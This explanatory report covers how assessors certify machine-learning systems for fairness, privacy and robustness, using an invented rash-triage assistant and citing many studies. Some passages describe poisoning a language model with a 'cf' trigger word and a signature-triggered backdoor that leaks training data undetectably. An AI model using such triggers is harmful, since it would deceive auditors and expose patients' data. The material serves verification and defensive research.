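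Meyer and colleagues tried the method on data about income, drug use and reoffending. Allowing for 0.2% of labels to be wrong, they could prove that 94.5% of the drug-use predictions would stay the same, but only 70.2% of those about income and 47.8% of those about reoffending. Allowing for 1%, they could prove it for only 3% of the reoffending predictions.

The program also certified predictions more often for some groups than for others. With 0.4% of the reoffending labels in doubt, it certified predictions for 50.4% of White women and no Black people. Retraining trees on randomly altered data also reversed more predictions for Black people, so the difference probably isn't just a weakness of the proof technique.

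The result depends heavily on how the assessor describes the bias. When the specification was changed from police having arrested too many Black people to police having arrested too few White people, Black men went from the least robust group to the most robust. An assessor should therefore publish the specification along with the result. A proof covers only the biases in the specification, and a robust prediction can still be wrong. If the program fails to find a proof, the prediction may still be robust, because the ranges can be wider than necessary.

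### How far the proofs reach

Linear models allow an exact answer because their prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, *z*₁*y*₁ + *z*₂*y*₂ + …, where *y* is a label and *z* is its influence on the prediction for the person in question. To find the worst case, the assessor changes the labels that push the prediction furthest towards the other answer. If these changes don't reverse the prediction, no others within the limit will. Meyer and colleagues (2023) used this method and found that if 1% of labels might be wrong, 49.3% of predictions about who earned over $50,000 could change. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives proofs for another simple method, which classifies people by the most similar records in the training data.

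Resistance is much harder to prove for neural networks, the kind of model behind image and language AI, because each training step depends on all the earlier ones. Most of the work on them concerns poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, but a proof that covers every possible corruption of 50 labels also covers 50 accidental errors. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, track a range of possible values for every parameter throughout training. In one test they retrained the last layer of a small network on eye scans, half of which showed a particular disease. About 20% of the scans showing the disease had to be mislabelled before the guaranteed accuracy fell to what the network had achieved without retraining. The guarantees generally weakened as networks grew.

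Exact proofs are even more limited. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) tested theirs only on single-layer models with at most 320 training records. With 100 records, their program could find the exact worst case within an hour only if five or fewer labels were wrong.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, had more success by training many models and combining their votes. They split 50,000 records of software tool use into 500 sets, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter language model on each. A wrong record can affect only the copy trained on it, so a few wrong records cannot overturn a large majority. In the median case, at least 249 records would have to change before the group chose a different valid tool. Running all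 500 copies in turn on one graphics chip took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

This method doesn't solve the problem for large language models. The proof covers only the fine-tuning data, and training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost far too much. Real biases can also affect more records than the proof allows. If doctors mislabelled 5% of the invented provider's 5,000 records from patients with dark skin, 250 labels would be wrong, one more than that median. Tracking ranges doesn't help either, because the ranges would widen over a huge number of training steps until they ruled out nothing. It is also hard to say what an unbiased version of the internet would contain. A stereotype may appear in millions of passages, with no label to correct.

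When a proof is out of reach, an assessor can look for a counterexample. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) rank the training labels most likely to affect one person's result, change a few of them, retrain the network and check whether the prediction changes. They tried this on more than 1,100 cases from seven datasets. A changed prediction shows that the result depends on those labels, but if the prediction stays the same, a different set of changes might still have reversed it. The method needs repeated retraining, so it is impractical for a large language model.

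### Auditing language models

Assessors usually test language models for bias by submitting the same case several times and changing only a detail that signals the person's group, such as a name. A consistent difference in the answers must then come from that detail. The assessor doesn't need to know the right answer, so biased labels cannot hide the difference.

Omar and colleagues used this design in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real. Each case came in 32 versions, one with no social description of the patient and 31 that assigned the patient to different groups. Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as clinically justified. They also recommended more CT and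 MRI scans for patients described as high-income.

Hiring audits have produced conflicting results. An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than similarly qualified men, but Black men scored lower than comparable candidates. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

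Karvonen and Marks made the hiring task more realistic in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), for example by describing the company and telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Instructions to avoid discrimination, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer worked reliably.

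An employer therefore can't assume that a model will favour the groups that people have favoured in the past, or that a result from one set of instructions will hold for another. It should audit the exact model and instructions it plans to use. The audits above cover models from 2025 or earlier, so their numbers may not apply to newer ones. They also can't show whether a difference came from the original training text or from later training on people's ratings of the model's answers.

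The method is harder to use on the invented rash assistant. An assessor can replace a name without changing anything else on a CV, but digitally darkening the skin in a photo may also change how the rash looks.

### Choosing a remedy

If the invented assistant failed its test, the provider would have four main options.

| Remedy | What the provider would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Collect more photos of dark skin, or have independent dermatologists relabel the existing ones | Expensive, and new photos repeat the old flaw if the same doctors label them |
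| Reweighting | Count each record from a patient with dark skin nine times, so that both groups have equal weight | Adds no information and gives wrong labels more influence |
| Changed training | Penalise the model during training for its error gap as well as its errors | With skewed labels, the penalty applies to the wrong gap |
| Adjusted thresholds | Recommend an urgent appointment at a lower score for patients with dark skin | Causes more needless appointments and requires the patient's skin tone |

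Of the remedies in the table, only new data can correct what the model has learned about urgent rashes on dark skin. In the health-cost case, the fix was to predict something closer to illness, and more cost records would not have helped. Relabelling can also start with a small sample. If independent dermatologists checked 500 "routine" photos of dark skin and disagreed with 40 of the labels, the provider would know that about 8% of such labels were doubtful and could decide whether to check the rest.

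Reweighting the data or changing the training method costs less because it reuses the existing data. These remedies make most sense when the labels are accurate but one group is small, though Cresswell notes that they can make that group's records easier to extract from the model. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) compared several such remedies on artificial data, where the researchers knew the unbiased answers. Existing methods generally made outcomes more equal, but their accuracy on the unbiased data was limited. The paper's own method builds an explicit assumption about the bias into training, such as how often one group's labels are wrong. The provider would need a good estimate of that rate, which is another reason to relabel a sample.

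Adjusting the cutoff is the quickest option, since it requires no retraining. Suppose the assistant recommends an urgent appointment at a score of 0.2 or higher and misses a larger share of urgent rashes on dark skin than on light skin. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 for patients with dark skin might equalise the miss rates by the next day. But if the model gives infections on dark skin the same scores as harmless rashes, no cutoff can separate them. The provider also needs trustworthy labels to choose the new cutoff.

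*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes reweighting and similar fixes as trial and error, because no theory yet predicts how a change to the data will affect the finished model. The provider would have to retest the assistant after each attempt, preferably on new patients. If it kept adjusting the model until the gap looked small on the same 7,300 people, the result might not hold for future patients.

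## How protecting one property can weaken another

If a provider reduces the error gap in the invented rash assistant and then retests only that gap, it could miss damage to privacy or dependability. Cresswell surveyed such side effects among five goals: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the ability to express uncertainty. In each of the ten possible pairs, Cresswell found that improving either goal can harm the other. Cresswell looked for harmful examples and set the helpful ones aside. The survey therefore shows that side effects are easy to find, but an assessor has to go back to the original experiments to learn how large they are.

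### Private training and small groups

DP-SGD clips every record's gradient to the same maximum length before adding noise, but the clipping affects some groups much more than others. Records produce large gradients when the model does badly on them, which tends to happen with groups that are rare in the training data. In ordinary training, those large gradients change the model until it does better on these groups, but clipping reduces their effect.

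Suppose a batch of 100 records includes 10 from patients with dark skin, each with a gradient of size 4, while the other 90 each have a gradient of size 1. Before clipping, the small group contributes 40 of the total gradient size of 130, or about 31%. After clipping at 1, it contributes 10 of 100, or 10%. These shares only roughly measure influence, because adding up sizes ignores the gradients' directions. Raising the limit to 4 would restore the group's share, but the noise has to grow with the limit, so keeping the same epsilon would require four times as much noise. Noise also does more damage to a small group, which has fewer records to average it out.

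Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) were the first to demonstrate the effect, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. In one experiment, they trained a model to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500, which left two or three 8s in a typical batch of 256 digits. With ordinary training, the model read 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly. With private training at an epsilon of 6.23, it still read 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s. With clipping but no noise, it read 93% of 8s, so most of the loss appeared only when they combined clipping and noise.

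The same thing happened when the researchers trained a model to recognise gender from photos of 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. It also reduced accuracy more on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 training examples. The groups for which the ordinary model was least accurate tended to lose the most accuracy. Group size was not the only factor, though, because the private model still recognised reptiles well in a set of wildlife photos where they were fairly rare.

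A similar effect occurs in language models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained private and ordinary versions of a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts, and the private version relied heavily on very common words. It did worse than the ordinary model for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, and better for people with very small vocabularies. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) cites later work by Srivastava and colleagues, who found that private fine-tuning can amplify stereotypes because it reduces the influence of examples that don't fit them. This is consistent with the clipping example, since text that contradicts a stereotype is usually rarer.

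### What extra weight on a small group reveals

Giving the small group more weight, for instance by counting each record from a patient with dark skin nine times, works badly with DP-SGD. If the provider multiplies the gradients by nine before clipping, clipping removes most of the increase. If it puts nine copies of each record into the training data, the patient's epsilon can rise from 1 to 9. An attacker who started from even odds could then reach 99.99% certainty that this patient's record was in the data, compared with 73% for a patient with light skin. The error gap might shrink, but the group that the provider was trying to help would have a much weaker privacy guarantee.

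Extra attention to small groups can also expose their members when the provider doesn't use differential privacy. Cresswell explains that training a model to be fairer makes it memorise more about individual members of these groups, which helps membership inference attacks. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) survey such side effects in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*. They add that the evidence concerns one fairness measure, which equalises error rates between groups. Other measures might have different effects.

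Cresswell reports that fairness training can protect a model against standard membership inference, because it makes the model behave more similarly towards different groups. The same training can leave the model more exposed to an attacker who takes each person's group into account. An assessor who ran only the standard attack would record an improvement in privacy and miss this added exposure.

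Leaving the most exposed patients out of the training data shifts the exposure to other patients, who then become the unusual ones. The assistant would also get worse at reading the excluded patients' rashes. Even measuring the error gap reduces privacy, since somebody has to record each test patient's skin tone. The invented clinic could limit this loss by recording skin tone only for volunteers in the test set and deleting it afterwards.

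### Training against altered inputs

Adversarial robustness, one part of dependability, is resistance to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause errors. It would matter to the invented clinic if patients learned to edit their photos to get an earlier appointment. The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training photo, an algorithm finds the tiny pixel change that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the changed photo with the original label.

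Adversarial training trains a model to give the same answer when a training photo is slightly altered. This gives individual photos more influence on the model and makes them easier to tell from photos outside the training set. In 2019, Song, Shokri and Mittal tested six defences against altered inputs. According to Cresswell, all six made membership inference more successful than against an undefended model. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof that larger training sets reduce this leakage, so a provider with few records has more reason to worry.

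Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and to widen the differences in accuracy between classes, which are the categories that the model predicts, such as kinds of rash. These wider differences would increase the error gap, which compares groups of patients, if the classes that lost the most accuracy were more common in one group. The assessor has to measure this, because a rare rash isn't necessarily more common in a minority group.

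### Checking a striking figure

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) describes an experiment that measured how often altered images fooled a model. Cresswell mistakenly reports its figures as showing that private training raised the success of membership inference attacks from 19% to 95%. The experiment didn't measure membership inference, and such a rise would be very strange because differential privacy exists to limit these attacks.

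Boenisch and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits and attacked each model with 1,000 altered images. The table gives results for one network. All three private models used the same amount of noise relative to the clipping limit, so they had the same epsilon.

| Training | Fooled by smaller alterations | Fooled by larger alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 83.2% |
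| Private, clipping at 1 | 22.6% | 72.4% |
| Private, clipping at 5 | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Private, clipping at 10 | 98.3% | 100.0% |

The clipping limit affected how easily the model was fooled far more than privacy itself did. A provider could meet the invented certificate's limit on epsilon with a model that is about as hard to fool as an ordinary one, or with one that almost any altered photo would fool. With a clipping limit of 1, larger alterations fooled the private model less often than the ordinary one. Even at that limit, the other network was somewhat easier to fool with small alterations, so the safe setting may differ from model to model.

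Some private models also looked robust when they weren't. A common attack follows the model's gradients to find a harmful alteration. In some private models most gradients were zero, so this attack stalled, but an attack that used only the model's answers fooled them easily. An assessor should therefore try both kinds. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022), by Bu and Zhang, reports that private training can produce robust models, but Duddu and colleagues say this result depends on the training settings. The table suggests why such studies disagree.

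Private training can also affect the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, which is another part of dependability. Cresswell notes that clipping makes models less well calibrated, and that attackers can exploit the extra information in a model's uncertainty estimates. If the clinic uses the assistant's confidence to decide which photos a doctor sees, it should recheck calibration after the provider switches to private training and keep the exact confidence figures from the public.

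### When one fix helps another

Private training can protect a model against a small number of bad records. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) introduce a software library that lets testers apply a defence and measure its effect on other risks. None of the 11 existing libraries they surveyed could do this across security, privacy and fairness. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to classify short texts as positive or negative. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training texts and gave all the altered texts the same label, so that the model would learn to assign that label to any text containing the word.

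| Corrupted training texts | "cf" worked, ordinary training | "cf" worked, epsilon of 8 | "cf" worked, epsilon of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost eliminated the effect of 67 corrupted texts but barely reduced the effect of 3,367. It also reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at an epsilon of 8 and up to 7.6 at an epsilon of 1. A tester who had tried only one of these two amounts of corrupted text would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well private training protects against it.

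The bottom row is more relevant to biased data. DP-SGD limits the influence of each individual record, so it can reduce the effect of a few careless labels, but it would not stop a habit shared by all the doctors who labelled the data. The mathematical guarantee stops being useful at an even smaller number of wrong labels than the practical protection does. With an epsilon of 1 per record, the guarantee for a group of 50 wrong labels is an epsilon of 50, which is too large to rule anything out. A proof of privacy therefore does not also prove robustness to biased data.

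Fairness training can also help privacy. Duddu and colleagues trained a model to predict income from census data while making its predictions reveal less about race and sex. This made it harder for an attacker who saw only the predictions to reconstruct the other details in a person's record. The average reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. But when each record had 20 or 30 details instead of ten, fairness training made no significant difference to the attack.

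In *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) tuned a privacy method to reduce unfairness. They randomized one recorded detail about each person, such as their sex, so that nobody could be sure of the true entry, instead of adding noise during training. At an epsilon of 1, the best version for two groups records members of the smaller group correctly about 82% of the time and members of the larger group half the time. When they used this method on data about law students and trained a model to predict who would pass the bar exam, two measures of unfairness between men and women nearly halved, with about the same accuracy. The gains were largest when the privacy protection was weak.

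This protects only the altered detail, so an attacker might still work out whether a person's record was in the training data. It would also do little for the rash assistant, which can detect skin tone from the photo. An assessor who used the altered entries for testing could be badly misled. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test patients have dark skin, and the error rates are 10% for them and 5% for everyone else. After the random changes, the group marked "dark skin" would contain about 82 patients who have it and 450 who don't. The measured error gap would be about 0.6 points instead of 5, so the assistant would seem to meet its 2-point limit. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh tested their own models on unaltered entries, and an assessor should do the same.

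### Is there a common cause?

Duddu and colleagues propose that overfitting and memorization underlie most side effects. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. They measure memorization separately for each training record. Suppose the rash assistant classifies a patient's rare rash correctly in 90% of training runs that include the patient's photo, but in only 20% of runs without it. The photo's memorization score is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

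Researchers can predict a defence's side effects by looking for a factor that links the defence to another risk. One such factor is how far training records lie from the boundary where the model's answer changes. Private training leaves records closer to that boundary, so a smaller alteration can push them across it, which should make the model easier to fool.

They compared such predictions with published results and found that most agreed. This is a fairly weak test, since they had identified the factors from the same literature. They also tested two new predictions, and both held. One concerned the effect of fairness training on reconstruction, and the other was that explaining a model's predictions would reveal the make-up of its training data, such as the proportion of women. They picked these two partly because they already had the software. Waheed and colleagues later studied a case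 that the method had left open, the effect of adversarial training on guessing people's race or sex, and found no consistent change.

Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows correlation, not causation, and that their prediction method doesn't cover how private or adversarial training affects fairness between groups, the conflict that matters most for the invented certificate. Memorization still explains a good deal. A model needs to remember something about rare cases to get them right, and what it remembers may identify the patient.

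In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) describe each goal as a demand for stability under a different change. Fairness requires predictions to stay the same when a person's group changes. Privacy requires the trained model to stay nearly the same when one person's record is added or removed. Robustness requires performance to hold up when the setting changes, for example at a new hospital. They argue that trade-offs arise when developers enforce these demands on all the information the model uses, without asking why each piece is predictive.

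Their solution is to map what causes what. In the rash assistant, skin tone affects how a rash looks in a photo, and it may also have affected how the doctors labelled it. A good model would use the first link and ignore the second. A blanket rule that skin tone must never affect the score would suppress both links.

Binkyte and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data about which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Adding noise to every input improved fairness but reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer patients' insurance type from other details. A model built with the correct causal map did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. But the researchers had generated the data from that same map, which gave the model an advantage. They acknowledge that full maps are rarely available and that some conflicts between properties may have no solution.

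Defining goals as stability demands also leaves out usefulness. An assistant that recommended an urgent appointment for every patient would satisfy all three demands perfectly, so the demands can conflict only if the assistant also has to be useful. The definitions also can't explain the results with handwritten digits. The method caused the harm there, because a different clipping limit raised the share of successful alterations from 22.6% to 95.3% while the privacy demand stayed the same.

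### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

One conflict follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. Without a certain patient's photo, the assistant would get the rare rash right in only 20% of training runs. If epsilon is 1 and delta is zero, adding the photo can multiply that probability by at most 2.718, so the assistant will get the rash right in at most 54% of runs. Better tuning can't raise this limit, but more patients with the same rash can. If there were three, and the assistant would get the rash right in 20% of runs without any of their photos, the limit with all three photos would be 96%.

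Ghoukasian and Asoodeh cite proofs that privacy and perfect fairness are incompatible in any model that makes useful predictions. If delta is zero, a private training method that could produce a certain model from one dataset has at least a tiny chance of producing it from any other. A useful model that treats two groups equally in one population will treat them unequally in some other population, so the method can't guarantee with certainty that the groups' error rates will always be equal. The invented certificate doesn't require this guarantee. It requires a gap of at most 2 points in one finished version, which the assessor can measure.

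The damage that DP-SGD does to small groups is well documented, but its size varies. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier finding that the damage arises mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. That finding concerned how well a model ranks cases, and the paper questions whether it also holds for accuracy. Mangold and colleagues proved limits in 2023 on how far privacy noise can shift a model's fairness. In their review *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026), Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan report that the shift shrinks with more data or a larger epsilon, but remains significant when the dataset is small or unbalanced. They also describe two methods for combining privacy with fairness whose accuracy dropped steeply when epsilon was below 2.

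The invented provider has a low epsilon and a small, unbalanced dataset, so it should expect a real conflict between its privacy and fairness requirements. Adding more photos of dark skin would probably reduce that conflict more than using a more sophisticated algorithm.

The case against adversarial training is less settled. All six defences tested in 2019 leaked, which is strong evidence about those methods but doesn't prove that every such defence must leak. The evidence linking private training to vulnerability to altered inputs is weaker still, because the results from Boenisch and colleagues come from small networks that recognise digits and depend heavily on one setting.

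### Retesting all three properties after every fix

Since nobody can yet predict these effects reliably, the provider and assessor have to measure them. Cresswell recommends ranking the goals before development, testing every goal after each change, and using the agreed ranking to settle any conflict. For the rash assistant, the routine could look like this:

1. Measure the current version on all three properties: dangerous misses in each scenario, epsilon and the results of privacy attacks, and errors by skin tone on independently labelled photos. Also retrain it with some doubtful labels changed, to see how many recommendations depend on them.
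2. Make one change at a time, and tune the settings for the new method.
3. Train the new version several times, because private training is random and one lucky run could hide a problem.
4. Repeat every test, adding attacks that suit the change. After a fairness fix, use a membership inference attack that takes skin tone into account. After a privacy fix, try altered photos that don't depend on gradients.
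5. Reject the change if any property falls below its required minimum, even if the others improve.

For step 3, *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure from Esipova and colleagues that compares how much average accuracy each group loses with private training. In the 2019 experiment with digits, the 8s lost 20 points and the 2s lost 1, a difference of 19.

Tuning also weakens the privacy guarantee. If the provider tries ten settings on the same patients' records, each with an epsilon of 1, the total epsilon is 10 by the simplest calculation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say they didn't count repeated runs in their own figures. The provider could avoid most of this loss by tuning on public photos first.

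Running the full dependability tests after every change would also require far too many patients. A smaller comparison can catch large problems early if the old and new versions classify the same photos. Suppose that on 500 photos of dark skin, the new version gets 25 wrong that the old one got right, and gets 5 right that the old one got wrong. Chance would produce such a lopsided split less than once in 1,000 tries. The assessor can save the full tests, with new patients, for the version the provider wants to release.

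If no single change works, the provider can compare the options. *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models at many combinations of epsilon and fairness limit, scoring each model on accuracy, privacy and fairness, and letting the people affected choose among them. For the clinic, the scores should also include dangerous misses in each scenario. The invented results below show how such a comparison might turn out.

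| Version | Scenarios passed, out of 20 | Epsilon | Measured error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20 | No limit | 0.9 points |
| Private training | 16 | 1 | 3.8 points |
| Private training, with nine copies of each dark-skin record | 19 | 1, but up to 9 for the copied patients | 0.8 points |
| Private training, with 20,000 more photos of dark skin | 20 | 1 | 0.9 points |

A provider that tested only the error gap would choose the version with nine copies, which fails on both dependability and privacy. Only the version with more photos meets all three requirements.

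## Why certifying all three together is hard

The hypothetical rash assistant met every requirement in the provider's own comparison once its training data included 20,000 more photos of dark skin. An assessor needs stronger evidence to certify it, and four things make this difficult: the number of tests needed, limited access to people's data and the model, findings of different kinds, and later changes to the system.

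### Forty tests that all have to succeed

The certificate's limit on dangerous misses applies to each scenario as a whole, so an assistant could meet it even with a much higher miss rate on dark skin than on light skin. The assessor should therefore test light and dark skin separately in each of the 20 scenarios, which makes 40 combinations.

At 2,995 urgent cases per cell, the assistant must handle 119,800 cases without a miss. An assistant that misses 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the certificate allows, would miss about 12 of them on average. Its chance of missing none is 0.9999¹¹⁹⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 160,000, so the zero-failure rule would almost certainly reject it.

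Running 40 tests doesn't raise an unsafe assistant's chance of certification above the 5% limit for each test, because the certificate requires passing all 40. Suppose the assistant is unsafe only on blurred photos of dark skin and perfect everywhere else. It will pass 39 tests, but it has at most a 5% chance of passing the remaining one, so its chance of getting the certificate is also at most 5%. More unsafe cells can't raise that figure. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle, and it means the assessor doesn't have to make each test stricter to account for the number of tests. Stricter tests would be needed if one pass were enough, since an assistant right at the limit in every cell would have an 87% chance of passing at least one of 40 independent tests.

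Even if a good assistant passed each test 95% of the time, it would pass all 40 only about 13% of the time. The best remedy is a longer test that allows a few misses per cell but keeps the 5% limit.

| Misses allowed per cell | Urgent cases per cell | Urgent cases in all | Chance that an assistant missing 1 in 10,000 passes every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 119,800 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 190,000 | 3% |
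| 2 | about 6,300 | 252,000 | 35% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 310,000 | 72% |
| 4 | about 9,150 | 366,000 | 90% |

The last row requires more than seven times as many urgent cases as the provider had patient records when it first trained the model. Even with that many cases, an assistant only twice as safe as the certificate requires would almost certainly fail.

An assessor can test fewer cases by accepting a weaker claim. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes a rule with a built-in tolerance. With 40,000 cases and a tolerance of 1 percentage point, a system passes if its measured error is no more than 1 point above the limit. The assessor can then conclude that its true error is no more than 2 points above the limit, and the chance of a wrong decision in either direction is at most 1 in 1,000. This tolerance is reasonable for a limit of 5%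 or 10%. With a limit of 0.1%, the rule would usually pass an assistant that missed 1% of urgent rashes, ten times the limit.

Merging similar scenarios also saves cases, but a problem in one of them could then disappear into the average.

### Measuring a gap without knowing who is in which group

To measure the error gap, the assessor must know which group each test patient belongs to. Patients may not want to reveal this, especially if the groups are based on ethnicity, disability or sexuality. One way to protect them is to change some labels at random. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh tuned this method for training data. In its simplest form, software on the patient's phone keeps the true group label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise replaces it with the other group's label. At an epsilon of 1, about 73% of labels stay correct.

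The flipping mixes the groups together. Suppose the test includes equal numbers from two groups, with true error rates of 7% and 3%. The people labelled as the first group are 73% members of it and 27% members of the other, so their error rate is about 5.9%. For the people labelled as the second group, it is about 4.1%. In general:

visible gap = (2 × 0.731 − 1) × true gap ≈ 0.46 × true gap

A 4-point gap shrinks to about 1.8 points, so an assistant with twice the permitted gap appears to meet the 2-point cap. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh proved that this kind of flipping can never increase the measured difference between groups in how often an outcome occurs, so when the outcome is an error, the distortion always makes the provider's system look fairer than it is.

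An assessor who knows the flipping rate can correct for it by dividing the visible gap by 0.46, but this also multiplies the random error by about 2.2. Keeping the margin of error at 1 percentage point then takes 1/0.46², or about 4.7, times as many people, which raises the sample from 3,650 to about 17,100 per group. Unequal groups shrink the visible gap further. If only a tenth of the people tested had dark skin, the visible gap would be about 19% of the true one.

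The rash photos already show skin tone, so the hypothetical clinic would do better to use volunteers' true labels. It would then need far fewer people, although volunteers may differ from its usual patients.

### What outputs cannot reveal

The provider may also refuse to show anyone the model or its training data, to protect trade secrets and patients' records. The assessor could then only send in photos and look at the recommendations. This is enough to estimate the rate of dangerous misses, because they show up in the recommendations, but it isn't enough to assess privacy.

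Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that an assessor who sees only outputs cannot establish any differential privacy guarantee. Their argument uses digital signatures, the codes that let a browser confirm a website's identity. A dishonest provider could build in a secret trigger so that the system returned its training data when an input carried a valid signature and answered normally otherwise. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the assessor could send photos for years without setting off the trigger. The proof assumes that nobody can forge these signatures, an assumption most internet security also depends on.

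A hidden trigger of this kind wouldn't affect the measured miss rate, because ordinary patients would never set it off. But differential privacy has to hold in the worst case, and testing on ordinary inputs can't rule out an exception.

Privacy attacks on a finished model have further drawbacks. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidential-DPproof* that to estimate the privacy loss more closely, an auditor needs some of the data and the model's intermediate updates, and usually has to run many attacks. Auditors can't judge robustness to biased training data from a model's outputs alone either.

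### Why looking inside is also hard

Full access to a system doesn't guarantee that an assessor can answer a question about it. The assessor might want to prove, for example, that no tiny change to a certain photo could turn an urgent recommendation into a routine one. In many neural networks, each artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input. Twenty neurons have about a million possible on-off patterns, and 300 have more patterns than there are atoms in the visible universe. Not every pattern can occur, but a method that must never be wrong may still have to rule out a great many of them.

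This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as difficult as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows. Bell and colleagues cite a proof that measuring how private an algorithm is can also be NP-hard.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish auditing, a search for a violation, from verification, a proof that none exists. An auditor who finds two nearly identical patients with different recommendations has shown that the assistant can treat similar people differently, but failing to find such a pair doesn't prove that none exists. Verification can provide that proof, but the standard exact methods don't scale beyond a few thousand neurons. Newer hybrid methods handle tens of thousands, still far fewer than most deployed networks have.

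NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Vidal and Ferry report that one important class of solvers has become 1,000 to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. They also point out that several models often predict about equally well, so a developer can choose the easiest to verify. This seems the most practical remedy for the rash assistant, because the provider can choose a model before commissioning expensive tests.

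Another option is to give up exactness. A program called CROWN tracks a range of possible values for each neuron, much as some of the bias proofs did for training. Its running time grows much more slowly than the number of on-off patterns, but it may fail to prove a true claim and can't reliably show that a claim is false.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography lets people check a model without seeing it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's parameters. The code reveals nothing about the parameters, but the provider cannot later substitute a different model without being detected. The provider then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can check to confirm that a statement about the committed model is true without learning anything else.

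*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used this method to give each customer a personal fairness certificate. In one test on German loan applications, the sensitive detail was whether the applicant was a foreign worker. The proof showed that changing this detail would not change the applicant's result, even if the other details also changed by up to a stated amount. Each proof took an average of 1.17 minutes and filled 43.5 kilobytes. The parameters stayed secret, but the proof revealed the network's layout and how many steps the check had taken. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of two to eight neurons.

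Confidential-PROFITT, an earlier system, lets the owner of a decision tree prove that the tree's yes-or-no splits obeyed a fairness rule during training. Yadav and colleagues chose to examine the finished model instead, so that their method works however the owner trained it.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) handled far larger networks by avoiding individual cases. It takes summary figures about two groups, such as the average of each input, and uses the hidden parameters to bound how much the network could magnify the differences between them. This gives an upper limit on the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, which is not the error gap in the invented certificate. Both groups could get urgent appointments equally often while the assistant missed far more infections in one of them. The researchers say their analysis can be extended to compare how often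 the network finds each group's true cases.

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, turned CROWN into a zero-knowledge system called PANDA. It proves that a model gives the same answer to every input within a small distance of a chosen one. On the larger networks they tested, producing a proof took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN openly. The timings come from a version without the full secrecy protections, which the researchers expect to add only a little time. PANDA checks a copy of the model with rounded numbers, and the researchers tested the effect of rounding by experiment instead of proving it harmless.

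Other systems prove that the provider followed a private training method. Shamsabadi and colleagues took about 100 hours to train an image classifier with a proven epsilon of 0.55 and an accuracy of 91% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. *VeriDP* describes a system that proves each training step separately, including the clipping and the noise, without revealing the data.

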